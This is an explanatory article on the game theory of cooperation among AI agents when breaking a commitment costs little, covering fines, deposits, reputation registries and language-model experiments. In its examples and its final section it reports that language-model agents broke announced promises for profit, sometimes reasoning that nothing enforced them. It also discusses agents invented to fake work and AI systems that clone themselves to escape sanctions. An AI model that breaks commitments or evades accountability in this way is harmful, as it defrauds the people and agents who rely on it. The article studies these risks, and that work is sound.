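# Stability of cooperation among AI agents when breaking a commitment costs little

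## Commitments, penalties and what it means for cooperation to be stable

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks such as searching, booking and paying for a person or a company. The other party to a deal may well be another agent working for somebody else. Agents that work together make promises to each other, and a promise is worth little unless breaking it carries a penalty. People and firms that break promises risk being taken to court and damaging long-standing reputations. AI agents often face only a slight penalty, such as a small fine, a small forfeited deposit or a somewhat worse rating. Researchers study how much cooperation such penalties can support using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and now also through experiments with language models.

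Suppose two retailers' agents agree to split a long list of suppliers, vet half each and swap results at a fixed hour. Vetting half the list costs an agent's owner 3 (say, in hundreds of euros) in computing and database fees, and each vetted half is worth 2 to each retailer. The unchecked list is already worth 1 to each. If both agents do their work, each owner ends up with 1 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 2. If one agent instead fills its half with invented entries, its owner saves the 3 and loses only the 2 that half would have brought, and so ends up with 3. The other owner, who paid for vetting, ends up with 0. The platform where the agents met charges 0.2 for a proven breach.

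Software for such deals already exists. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes two examples. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, lets programs pay each other over the web. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, a client funds a task, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client.

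A *commitment* is an agent's announced promise to act in a certain way, which it can still break, and a *breach* is an act that breaks it. The *gain from breach*, g, is what an agent earns by breaking its commitment while the others keep theirs, before any penalty. In the supplier case, g = 3 − 2 = 1. The *penalty*, F, is what the agent loses once someone establishes the breach, whether the money vanishes, goes to the victim or comes out of a deposit. If breaches are detected with probability q, the expected penalty is qF. With F = 0.2, an agent that breaks its commitment still gains 0.8 even when detection is certain (q = 1).

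### The prisoner's dilemma

The supplier deal is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known *social dilemma*. In a social dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Each cell below gives the first agent's payoff and then the second's, before any penalty.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
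| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses this game to isolate the problem of commitment. It would help if one player could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. Better information or more conversation would not help, because both players already know everything about the game.

One option *dominates* another when it does better whatever the others do. Defecting brings 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it dominates cooperating. The fine of 0.2 changes nothing, because in a single encounter only an expected penalty above g reverses the choice. (Sometimes the removal of dominated options makes further ones dominated in the game that remains. Repeating the removal is *iterated dominance*, though here one pass is enough.)

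A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switches to cooperating gets 0 instead of 1. Both agents prefer mutual cooperation to this outcome, but mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a *subgame perfect equilibrium* as one that remains an equilibrium after every history, including histories that arise only when somebody has deviated. Suppose a cheated agent can file a complaint that costs the cheat 2 and the complainant 0.5. If both agents threaten to complain, cooperating is a Nash equilibrium. But once a breach has happened, complaining only costs the complainant money, so the threat is empty and the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. The same backward reasoning also undoes cooperation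 over a series of deals with a known end. Nothing can punish a breach in the last deal, so both agents defect there, which leaves the second-to-last deal without a threat either, and so on back to the first.

A behaviour is *evolutionarily stable* in a population if rare agents who behave differently do not spread. Among cooperators who meet at random, a rare defector earns 3 while the rest earn 2, so defectors multiply. Among defectors, a rare cooperator earns 0 while the rest earn 1, so cooperators die out. Defection is therefore the evolutionarily stable behaviour.

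### From talk to binding code

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" commitment devices, which change an agent's incentives (through a penalty, for instance), from "hard" ones, which remove options, as when an invading force burns its boats. A weak commitment is a soft one with little money at stake.

The extreme case is a promise that carries no penalty if broken. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested such promises with pairs of identical language models playing a board game, in which a player could promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves. Across six models, players failed to make an average of 32% of the promised payments, ranging from 1% for Haiku-4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. These figures include payments missed because a player had run out of chips, as well as those where the player reneged.

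A commitment can differ from talk only in the penalty for breaking it. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), learning agents make bilateral deals over how much effort to put into cutting methane. An agent that falls short of its highest accepted promise incurs a fixed penalty, and setting that penalty to zero reduces the deals to talk.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists devices that sit further along this range: escrow payments (money that a third party holds until the work is done), assurance contracts (pledges that bind only if enough others pledge too) and ordinary legal contracts. The contracts that Wyse and colleagues tested fall at about the same point or just past it. In one version, a judge model rereads the whole negotiation at each turn and decides whether the agreement covers a proposed move. In another, the terms are turned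 into a small data file that a program executes, and if a player has too few chips to honour them, it immediately scores zero for the game.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that blocks actions that would break a contract. In its example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa, with 300 euros held in escrow. The agency's agent wants to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but every booking passes through a program called the Airlock, which executes it only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the contract holds throughout. The contract requires a recorded hotel rating of at least 7 out of 10. The hotel that pays commission is rated 5, and a second request returns the same rating, so the booking is never executed. Under a weak commitment, the agent could have booked the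 hotel anyway, taken the commission and paid the fee for breaking the contract. The guarantee depends on the contract saying what the parties meant and on accurate descriptions of the tools, and the construction so far covers only one agent under one contract.

The other hard commitment device is published program code. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation, describes a 2004 construction by Moshe Tennenholtz in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. One such program cooperates if the two codes are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium of a one-off dilemma even without a fine. The agenda also notes that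 it may be impossible to verify that the published code actually controls the player's choice.

Commitments that are harder to break are not always better. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through, and classes the ability to make such commitments as "dual-use". This ability can support extortion as well as trade, and a commitment that nobody can leave may prevent a rescue when the stakes turn out to be high.

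### Small compared with what?

It is easy to tell whether a penalty of 0.2 is small in the supplier case, but harder when the agreement is longer. For example, the two agents might agree on ten lists instead of one, where each list is the same dilemma as before.

| Yardstick | Amount for ten lists | A penalty of 1.5 is |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one breach | 1 | large |
| Gain from breaking the whole agreement while the other agent keeps it | 10 | small |
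| Total value of cooperation, to both owners together | 20 | small |

If the platform inspects every list and charges 1.5 for each breach it finds, cheating on any list loses money. If it inspects once at the end and charges 1.5 in total, an agent that cheats on all ten lists comes out 8.5 ahead. Two papers could therefore report opposite conclusions about whether a penalty of 1.5 sustains cooperation in the same job, without contradicting each other. Imperfect detection weakens the penalty further. At q = 0.5 the expected penalty is 0.75, which is less than the gain of 1 from a single breach.

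The literature uses all of these comparisons, often without naming them. Gatta and colleagues let a platform confiscate a dishonest agent's stake but assume that the stake is always smaller than the sum the agent can run off with, so the loss of future business must provide part of the deterrence in their model. The climate model's fixed charge is the same for a slight shortfall as for doing nothing, so it can exceed what a player saves by falling slightly short and still be well below what it saves by doing nothing. Salizzoni and colleagues have players pay many small deposits into a pot that they get back at the end. Each deposit is small relative to the total value of cooperation, but the pot grows in proportion to the length of the game, while its cost in present value stays bounded. Quoting that result as proof that "small deposits are enough" is misleading without adding that the sum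 at risk near the end is not small.

### Why penalties between AI agents may be weak

Part of the explanation is legal. As Ciliberto and colleagues note, an AI agent is not generally a legal person that must answer for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may be liable. The owners' liability is also limited, because few legal regimes hold anyone liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents*. An owner who only told an agent to make a million dollars foresees very little of what it will do. Agents could instead be liable in their own name, like corporations, but then they would need assets that a court can seize. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage and whose value capped the master's liability. Such a fund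 assures the victim of some compensation, but it also caps F, because if liability stops at the fund, an agent with 0.2 in it cannot lose more than 0.2.

Someone also has to establish that a breach took place. Invented supplier entries can look identical to vetted ones, and a client often cannot inspect how a hired agent made its choices. Ratings might provide this evidence if they recorded real dealings. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ERC-8004, a public blockchain registry in which agents have identities and clients leave feedback, from its launch in January 2026 to mid-May. It had drawn more than 170,000 registrations, but the feedback was rarely tied to a verifiable transaction. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents, depending on the blockchain. Only 3% to 15% of the registrations led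 to a valid file with a working service behind it, so these figures describe a young and mostly empty market, but they show that a bad rating there can currently carry little weight.

An AI that breaks a commitment may also disappear before it can be punished. AI systems can "copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will", write Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) in *How to Count AIs*, and a sanction on a different AI does not deter the one that misbehaved. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares an agent that clones itself and takes fresh credentials to a "phoenix company", which reappears under a new name without its old debts. Gatta and colleagues point out that even if a new identity is easy to get, an agent still loses by abandoning a good reputation if demand takes long to rebuild. Arbel and colleagues propose using the law to give agents more to lose by vanishing. Agents would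 run companies owned by identifiable humans, and each company would hold the money and computing power its agents need for their goals. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption would be insufficient.

### What "stable" can mean

Many contracts contain some form of the rule that only an agent that kept its own side may complain. If we add this rule to the supplier deal with one list and a penalty of 1.5, an agent that cheats alone gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If both cheat, neither can complain, and both get 1 as before.

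An agent that deviates alone from cooperation gets 1.5 instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Much of the theory of penalties requires only this, or its subgame perfect version.

Cooperation is not the only equilibrium here. An agent that expects the other to cheat gets 0 by working and 1 by cheating, so mutual cheating is also an equilibrium. The complaint rule has turned the dilemma into a *coordination game*, in which cooperating is best for a player who expects the others to cooperate. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on what they expect of each other, and theory alone may not settle that. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports a theorem that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support cooperation in subgame perfect equilibrium, given any outcome that all players strictly prefer to some Nash equilibrium of the original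 game. But a model may fail to recognise such an equilibrium, choose it or carry it out correctly, and six language models playing under these arrangements reached very different levels of cooperation.

A third question is whether cooperation survives when owners replace their agents with more successful ones. Tewolde models this with replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than the average take a growing share of the population. With no arrangement to support cooperation, the one model that sometimes cooperated, GPT-4o, disappeared. In the supplier deal with the complaint rule, the outcome depends on how many agents cooperate at the start. If a share x of the agents cooperate and meet at random, a cooperator earns 2x on average and a cheat earns 1.5x + (1 − x), so cooperators do better only when x is above two-thirds. Under the same penalty, a population that starts with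 90% cooperators therefore moves towards full cooperation, while one that starts with 60% moves towards none.

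## The penalty against the gain from a single breach

Suppose the supplier deal happens only once and the other agent keeps its promise. An agent that also keeps its promise earns 2. An agent that breaks it earns 3 but loses F with probability q, which leaves 3 − qF on average. Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good when qF ≥ 1. For deals in general, the condition is

qF ≥ g,

so the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain from breach. By this yardstick, a penalty is small if its expected value falls short of g.

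The reasoning comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). Becker assumes that people commit an offence when its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. In the notation used here, an offence that brings Y has an expected utility of qU(Y − F) + (1 − q)U(Y), where U converts money into utility. For an agent that cares only about its average earnings, this reduces to Y − qF. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which is an expected punishment of $100.

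Only the product of q and F matters to such an agent, so a platform could inspect half as often if it doubled the fine. Becker points out that this saves money, because inspections use up resources and a higher fine does not. But the platform cannot make this swap if penalties are capped. If F cannot exceed 1.5, the platform has to catch at least two breaches in three, and if F cannot exceed 0.2, no amount of inspection is enough. If the platform fines innocent agents with probability w, keeping the promise no longer avoids the fine entirely, and the condition becomes stricter: (q − w)F ≥ g.

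An agent could also invent only some of its supplier entries. Inventing a share s of them saves 3s in fees and loses 2s in value, so the agent gains s. If the platform always detects invented entries and charges a flat fine of 0.2 however many there are, an agent that invents less than a fifth of its entries loses money, while one that invents all of them still gains 0.8. Stigler makes the same point about thieves: if a thief would lose a hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal 5,000. A fine proportional to s would avoid this, but it would deter nothing unless it reached 1 for a full breach.

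### When both agents promise and both defect

In the running example, defecting gains an agent 1 whatever the other agent does, so defection is dominant if the expected penalty is below 1 and cooperation is dominant if it is above 1. Not every dilemma has a single threshold like this. If the victim of a lone defector got −1 instead of 0, defecting against a defector would gain 2. An expected penalty of 1.5 would then deter defection against a cooperator but not against a defector, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be equilibria.

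If the penalty is too small, promising can leave both agents worse off than if they had never promised. The table shows their payoffs when every breach is detected and fined 0.2.

| | No promises | Promises, fine destroyed | Promises, fine paid to the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Only the first defects** | 3, 0 | 2.8, 0 | 2.8, 0.2 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

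Two agents that promise and then defect each get 1 − F if the fine is destroyed. Agents that foresee this will refuse to promise, because the promise changes nobody's behaviour and only exposes them to the fine. If each pays its fine to the other, the two payments cancel and both agents get 1, as they would without promises.

The threshold is the same no matter who receives the money. With compensation, an agent facing a defector gets F by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so F must still be at least 1. Compensation only reduces the total loss when cooperation fails. Becker treats fines as transfers, which cost society almost nothing apart from the cost of collecting them, whereas a destroyed fine is a real loss.

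When the fine is destroyed, a penalty just below the threshold does the most damage. For example, a fine of 9 with a one-in-ten chance of detection has an expected penalty of only 0.9, so both agents still defect, and each ends up with 0.1 on average.

### Hunting together

Small fines work better in coordination games. In *The Stag Hunt* (2001), Brian Skyrms analyses a story from Rousseau in which two hunters can pursue a deer together or catch hares separately. Hunting the deer together gives each hunter a payoff of 4, hunting it alone gives 0, and catching hares gives 3 whatever the other does. Two software agents deciding whether to switch to a new data format face the same kind of choice if switching benefits them only when both do it.

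A hunter who breaks a promise to a partner who keeps it gets 3 instead of 4. The gain from breach is therefore −1, and the condition qF ≥ g holds without any penalty. But each hunter must trust the other to hunt the deer. If a hunter thinks the other will do so with probability p, joining the hunt brings 4p on average, while catching hares always brings 3. Joining is therefore at least as good only if p is at least 3/4. A hunter who considers the other's two choices equally likely expects 2 from the deer and 3 from the hares, so catches hares. Game theorists therefore call catching hares the *risk-dominant* equilibrium.

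Now suppose both hunters promise to hunt the deer, and anyone who catches hares instead always pays a fine F. Catching hares then brings 3 − F, so hunting the deer is at least as good if p ≥ (3 − F)/4.

| Fine | Hunting the deer pays if the other hunts it with a probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 70% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 0% |

A fine of 0.2 changes the choice of hunters who are between 70% and 75% confident that the other will hunt the deer. A fine of 1 is enough for a hunter who has no idea what the other will do. But catching hares remains an equilibrium for any fine F below 3, because a hunter who is sure of being alone with the deer gets 0 from it and 3 − F from the hares. With a fine of 0.2, two distrustful hunters can therefore end up with 2.8 each, less than the 3 they would get from hares if they had promised nothing.

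The same thresholds apply to a population that gradually adopts whatever earns more. Skyrms notes that such a population returns to catching hares if nearly everyone in it already does. With a fine of 0.2, the share of deer hunters needed for a recovery falls from 75% to 70%, so the fine only helps a population that already has nearly enough deer hunters to recover without it.

Language models have cooperated in this kind of game without any fine. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four different models play a four-player stag hunt. The cooperation rate was 0% without communication and 96.7% when each model could first send a one-word message, which was free and non-binding. Messages were less helpful in a repeated game in which models contributed to a common pot and could pay to punish each other. When the pot multiplied contributions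 by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184 to 128, because models that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

### A preference for honesty as the smallest penalty

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that even in a coordination game, a promise with no penalty for breaking it may convey no information. In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who intends to play safe still gains if the other cooperates, getting 8 instead of 7. Players therefore have reason to promise cooperation whether or not they mean it, so a cautious listener learns nothing from the promise. A fine above 1 for breaking the promise would remove the reason to promise falsely, because a false promise gains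 a player at most 8 − 7 = 1.

Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, Meaning and Games*, ask whether a far weaker sanction would be enough. In their model, two players send each other messages at the same time, read them and then act. Everyone agrees on what the messages mean. Each action has a message that promises it, and another message promises nothing. When two strategies bring exactly the same payoff, the players prefer the more honest one, but they would lie for the slightest gain. Economists call such preferences *lexicographic*, after the way a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

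This tie-breaker does not remove the bad equilibrium from a single encounter, since both players can promise nothing and play safe. Demichelis and Weibull instead consider a large population that plays Aumann's game repeatedly and in which more profitable behaviour spreads. They argue that a state where everyone plays safe and earns 7 cannot last.

1. At least one message goes unused. If players sent every message, including the one that promises nothing, all of them would have to be honest, because a liar could earn the same by promising nothing and would prefer to. But then a player who had promised to cooperate would sometimes meet one who had promised to play safe. Both would keep their word, and the cooperator would get 0 when playing safe would have brought 7.
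2. Since nobody sends the unused message, it costs players nothing to change how they would react to it. These reactions can drift until nobody would punish a player for sending it.
3. A few newcomers start to send the message and use it to recognise each other. They earn 9 among themselves and 7 against everyone else, so they spread.

The economist Arthur Robson described this "secret handshake" in 1990, but he assumed that an unused message existed. Such newcomers cannot displace a population that already earns 9, because nobody can earn more. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only evolutionarily stable outcome. It does not require honesty, since everyone may say "I will play safe" and then cooperate.

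The outcome can be less efficient if only one player can speak. Demichelis and Weibull show that evolution then selects the speaker's favourite equilibrium. In one of their examples, the speaker gets 3 and the listener 1, although another equilibrium would give the speaker 2 and the listener 6.

None of this carries over to the prisoner's dilemma. Breaking a promise there gains 1, so a preference for honesty that only decides between equal payoffs would not prevent it. A defector could also copy the handshake and take 3 from every newcomer who cooperates.

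Heller (2014), in a comment also titled *Language, Meaning, and Games*, replaces the tie-breaker with a small penalty for lying, which players weigh against their other payoffs. In Heller's game, two players each choose a, b or c. Each gets 3 if both choose a, 2 if both choose b, 1 if both choose c, and nothing if their choices differ. Suppose each player first sends one of four messages at random, and both then play c if the messages match and b if they don't. They earn 1 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.75 instead of the possible 3.

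This inefficient behaviour is evolutionarily stable when lying is free. Every message is in use, so newcomers have no secret handshake available. If newcomers sent one message more often than the rest, that message would meet itself more often and bring the low payoff of 1 more often. A small cost of lying only shifts the proportions slightly. With a cost of 0.02 per lie, Heller's formulas give approximately these values:

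| Message | Share of players sending it | Chance that it is a lie | Payoff before the cost of lying | Payoff after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises nothing | 26% | 0% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Promises a | 24% | 100% | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Promises b | 25.5% | 25.5% | 1.745 | 1.74 |
| Promises c | 24.5% | 75.5% | 1.755 | 1.74 |

Players send a message slightly less often if it is more likely to be a lie, which raises its payoff just enough to offset the penalty for lying. They therefore keep sending all four messages, and nobody ever plays *a*. This balance is impossible if honesty only breaks ties, because everyone then prefers the more profitable of two messages, however small the difference, and the more honest one only when the payoffs are equal.

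Heller concludes that the 2008 result depends on this jump in preferences, not on the small cost of lying. A tie-breaker unrelated to honesty has the same effect. For example, if one of two messages is slightly harder to pronounce and players care about this only when payoffs are equal, only efficient outcomes are stable.

Heller's version describes a fine better, because an agent can weigh a fine against other amounts of money. The theorem of Demichelis and Weibull therefore gives no reason to expect a tiny fine to rid a population of a bad equilibrium. An agent trained to be honest whenever honesty doesn't lower its payoff would fit Demichelis and Weibull's assumption more closely. Even then, Heller argues, the inefficient behaviour can persist if agents spread according to their earnings alone. The disagreement matters less for games with only two actions, such as the stag hunt. Earlier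 work that Heller cites found that with two actions and many messages, only approximately efficient outcomes are stable even when the messages themselves don't affect payoffs.

### Penalties that only their bearer knows

Agents may also face different penalties without knowing each other's. One agent's owner may have assets that a court can seize, while another's has almost none. Suppose a breach costs "strong" agents 1.5 and "weak" agents 0.2, every breach is detected, and the fines go to no one. If both parties to the supplier deal promise to cooperate, strong agents keep their promises and weak ones do not. If 80% of agents are strong, a strong agent earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, while a weak one earns 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 2.4. If fewer than half are strong, a strong agent earns less than 1 on average and does better to refuse the deal.

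Strong agents would like to announce their strength, but weak agents can make the same announcement. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a sender who wants a listener to overestimate some private quality. Lying lowers the sender's payoff, for instance through penalties after random audits, and bigger lies lower it more. In the equilibria that Kartik analyses, almost every sender exaggerates, and the listener allows for it. High-quality senders cluster on the highest claims, so the listener cannot tell them apart. As the loss from lying approaches zero, claims become extremely inflated and much of the information disappears. When the penalty for false statements is small, agents' claims are therefore a poor guide to which of them face a large penalty for breaches.

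Agents might instead reveal their strength through the contracts they offer. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) finds that under certain conditions this fails completely, and every agent earns what the weakest agent would earn if everyone knew its penalty.

Li's main example is a loan. A borrower offers an interest rate r, and a lender then chooses an amount i to lend. Lending costs the lender i + i²/2 in total, and the loan is worth 2i to the borrower. The borrower later either repays i(1 + r) or breaches, in which case a court seizes the borrower's assets, worth θ, and gives them to the lender. The penalty F is θ, and the gain g from a breach is the repayment avoided, i(1 + r). If detection is certain (q = 1), the condition qF ≥ g becomes θ ≥ i(1 + r), and the borrower repays when it holds.

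A lender who is sure of repayment earns ri − i²/2 from lending i at interest rate r, so it lends i = r. This leaves the borrower with r − r², which is highest at r = 0.5. The repayment, r(1 + r), is then 0.75, so only a borrower with assets of at least 0.75 can credibly offer this rate. When the lender knows the borrower's assets, θ, a borrower with less than 0.75 offers the highest rate it would still honour, which solves r(1 + r) = θ.

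| Borrower's assets, known to the lender | Interest rate and size of loan | Borrower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.306 | 0.212 |
| 0.75 or more | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Now suppose that only the borrower knows θ, which is 0.1 for weak borrowers and 0.8 for strong ones, and that 80% of borrowers are strong. The two types cannot both make the offers they would make if the lender knew their assets, because a weak borrower would gain by copying the strong borrower's offer of 0.5. It would receive a loan of 0.5, breach, lose its assets and end up with 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 instead of 0.083.

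Both types of borrower might instead offer a rate of 0.5, with only the strong ones repaying. The lender expects one borrower in five to breach, so it lends only 0.2. A strong borrower repays 0.3 and keeps 0.1, while a weak one gives up its assets and keeps 0.3. The lender and both types of borrower do better than if all borrowers offered the weak type's rate of 0.092 and repaid.

However, a strong borrower can upset this arrangement by offering a rate of 0.19. At this rate, a lender would lend 0.19 if it were sure of repayment, and never more. A weak borrower would breach again and get at most 0.38 − 0.1 = 0.28, less than the 0.3 it already has. A strong borrower would get 0.19 × 0.81 ≈ 0.154 instead of 0.1. Only a strong borrower can gain from the new offer, so the lender should conclude that it comes from one. This inference follows the *Intuitive Criterion*, a rule that In-Koo Cho and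 David Kreps proposed in 1987. After an unexpected offer, the rule excludes any type that would lose by making it, whatever the other side believed, provided that some other type could gain. Strong borrowers therefore switch to the lower rate, which ends the arrangement.

In the only arrangement that survives, all borrowers offer 0.092, repay and get 0.083. A strong borrower cannot count on doing better by offering 0.5, because a weak borrower would profit even more from that offer if the lender believed it. The lender may therefore suspect a weak borrower and lend only 0.067, which would leave the strong borrower with 0.033.

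Li's general proof has the same structure, and it holds however rare the weakest type is. If several types offer the same contract in equilibrium, all of them must honour it, because otherwise those that do could do better by offering less generous terms. The weakest type then gets no more than it would if its penalty were public. Stronger types get no more than the weakest, since it can copy any offer they make and has less to lose from a breach. And every type can secure the weakest type's payoff by offering that type's contract, which all of them would honour.

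The theorem covers a single deal in which one side makes a promise and the other then decides how much to invest or deliver. The promising side always wants more, but the more it receives, the more tempting a breach becomes. The other side does less if it expects a breach, and stronger incentives cost more to honour. After a breach the promised terms no longer matter, and the promising side's only private information is its penalty. The main version also assumes that whenever the promising side is indifferent between honouring and breaching, so is the other side, as happens when a breach only moves money between them. Li extends the result to penalties that compensate nobody, such as a statutory fine on a government agency that fails to pay a supplier, provided the supplier does not randomise. In another extension, the other side can refuse the deal. If the promising side would rather have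 no deal than one on the weakest type's terms, no trade takes place, even for strong types that could have traded if their penalties had been public.

Therefore, only measures that improve the worst case help. In the loan example, requiring every borrower to have assets of at least 0.4 would raise everyone's payoff from 0.083 to 0.212. Raising the strong borrowers' assets from 0.8 to 8 would not help as long as the lender cannot see them. Credit ratings help if they separate some borrowers from the weakest, but each borrower then gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower in its rating band.

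How far this applies to AI agents depends on how they interpret unusual offers. The better arrangement at a rate of 0.5 collapses only because the lender takes a lower rate as proof of strength. Lenders that do not draw this conclusion could sustain the arrangement, and everyone would be better off. Li also notes that earlier studies of repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion, that private information affects the best contract. In those studies, the side making the promise is credible because future dealings are valuable.

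## How language-model agents behave when a promise is cheap to break

The condition qF ≥ g describes an agent that considers only money, and so breaks a promise whenever the gain g exceeds the expected penalty qF. Language models learn from human writing, in which promises and rules matter somewhat for their own sake, so they might keep promises that this agent would break. They might also miscalculate the gain or the expected penalty.

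### Nine models and no penalty

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine language models into six one-off games for groups of three, four or five. Each player publicly announces an action and then privately chooses one. Players face no penalty for breaking their announcement, so F = 0. For every distinct combination of announcements, the researchers told the model what it and the others had announced, then asked five times what it would actually do. They recorded the most common answer.

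One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which the players split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish brings 10 in enjoyment and costs 8, while the cheap one brings 5 and costs 2. If one of three diners announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, that diner enjoys 5 more and pays 2 more (a third of the extra 6), for a net gain of 3. If all three do this, each ends up with 2 instead of 3.

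Across all six games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are hard to interpret alone because a model would have gained nothing by breaking many of its announcements. In the dining game, a model that always orders the expensive dish departs from its announcement in exactly half the scenarios, those in which it announced the cheap one. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, broke every promise to order the cheap dish, as a pure payoff maximiser would. With three diners, DeepSeek-v3.2 had the same 50% rate as GPT-5, but because it always ordered the cheap dish, even when it had promised to order the expensive one.

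Shi and colleagues therefore sort breaches into four classes by their effects, assuming that the other players do what they announced. The last column shows how often models committed each class of breach when it was available.

| Class of breach | Agent's own payoff | Result for the group | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
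| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | 19.3% |

Breaking a promise can benefit the other agents, as a fishing game illustrates. Three agents may each catch up to five fish, but if they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Suppose one model announces a catch of two and the others announce four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches one fish instead of two, it saves the lake and gets one fish, which is a win-win breach. If it catches none, it also saves the lake but gets nothing, which is an altruistic breach.

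In the games with only two options, models took more than 70% of their opportunities to gain from a breach. The figure for selfish breaches is lower partly because of how Shi and colleagues count opportunities, although they take it as a sign that models hold back when others would suffer. In their weakest-link game, each player receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own effort. A player that announced an effort of 5 when the lowest other announcement is 1 would get −7 by keeping its word. Dropping to 0 would bring 0 and hurt the group, so the scenario contains a selfish opportunity. But dropping to 1 would bring 1 and hurt nobody, so a model that simply picks the option with the highest payoff is counted as having passed up a selfish breach.

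The diner's dilemma is a cleaner test because an agent can gain only by harming the group. The published breakdown implies that models broke 70% to 82% of their promises to order the cheap dish, depending on group size. In a game of contributions to a common pot, where gaining also requires harming the group, they broke about two-thirds of their promises to contribute. Qwen3-30B broke none of these promises. However, it also stuck to its announcement in most weakest-link scenarios where a breach would have helped it and hurt nobody, so it may just have repeated what it had announced.

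Most of the nine models usually break a promise when doing so is profitable and carries no penalty, roughly as predicted. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

### Whether the models noticed

Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, grade the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches on a five-point scale for awareness of breaking a promise. They conclude that most models break promises without expressing any such awareness, and that they usually do so because they pursue payoffs unreflectively rather than because they intend to deceive.

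Their counts support a weaker claim. About 50% of the reasoning traces never mention the announcement, and another 4% mention it without acknowledging any departure from it. In 30%, the model acknowledges the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". In the remaining 16%, it openly refers to breaking a promise or reasons strategically about the announcements. Only four of the nine models had most of their breaches in the first two groups. The prompt asked for "brief reasoning", so a model that left out the announcement may still have taken it into account.

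Individual traces vary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared penalty and gain when it justified one breach by noting that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules". In another trace, Qwen3-30B argued for keeping a promise to catch no fish, but its recorded choice was five, which looks more like a mistake than a deception.

### Promises that models make themselves

The main limit of this experiment is that the researchers assigned the announcements. Each model read that it had "publicly announced" something it had never chosen to say, and the prompt told it to maximise its payout. Assigning the announcements gave every model the same choices, so the comparison between them is fair. Shi and colleagues add that models willing to break an assigned promise would probably break their own too. This is plausible but uncertain, because a model that chooses its own announcement might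 announce only what it intends to do, or it might promise cooperation to exploit whoever believes it.

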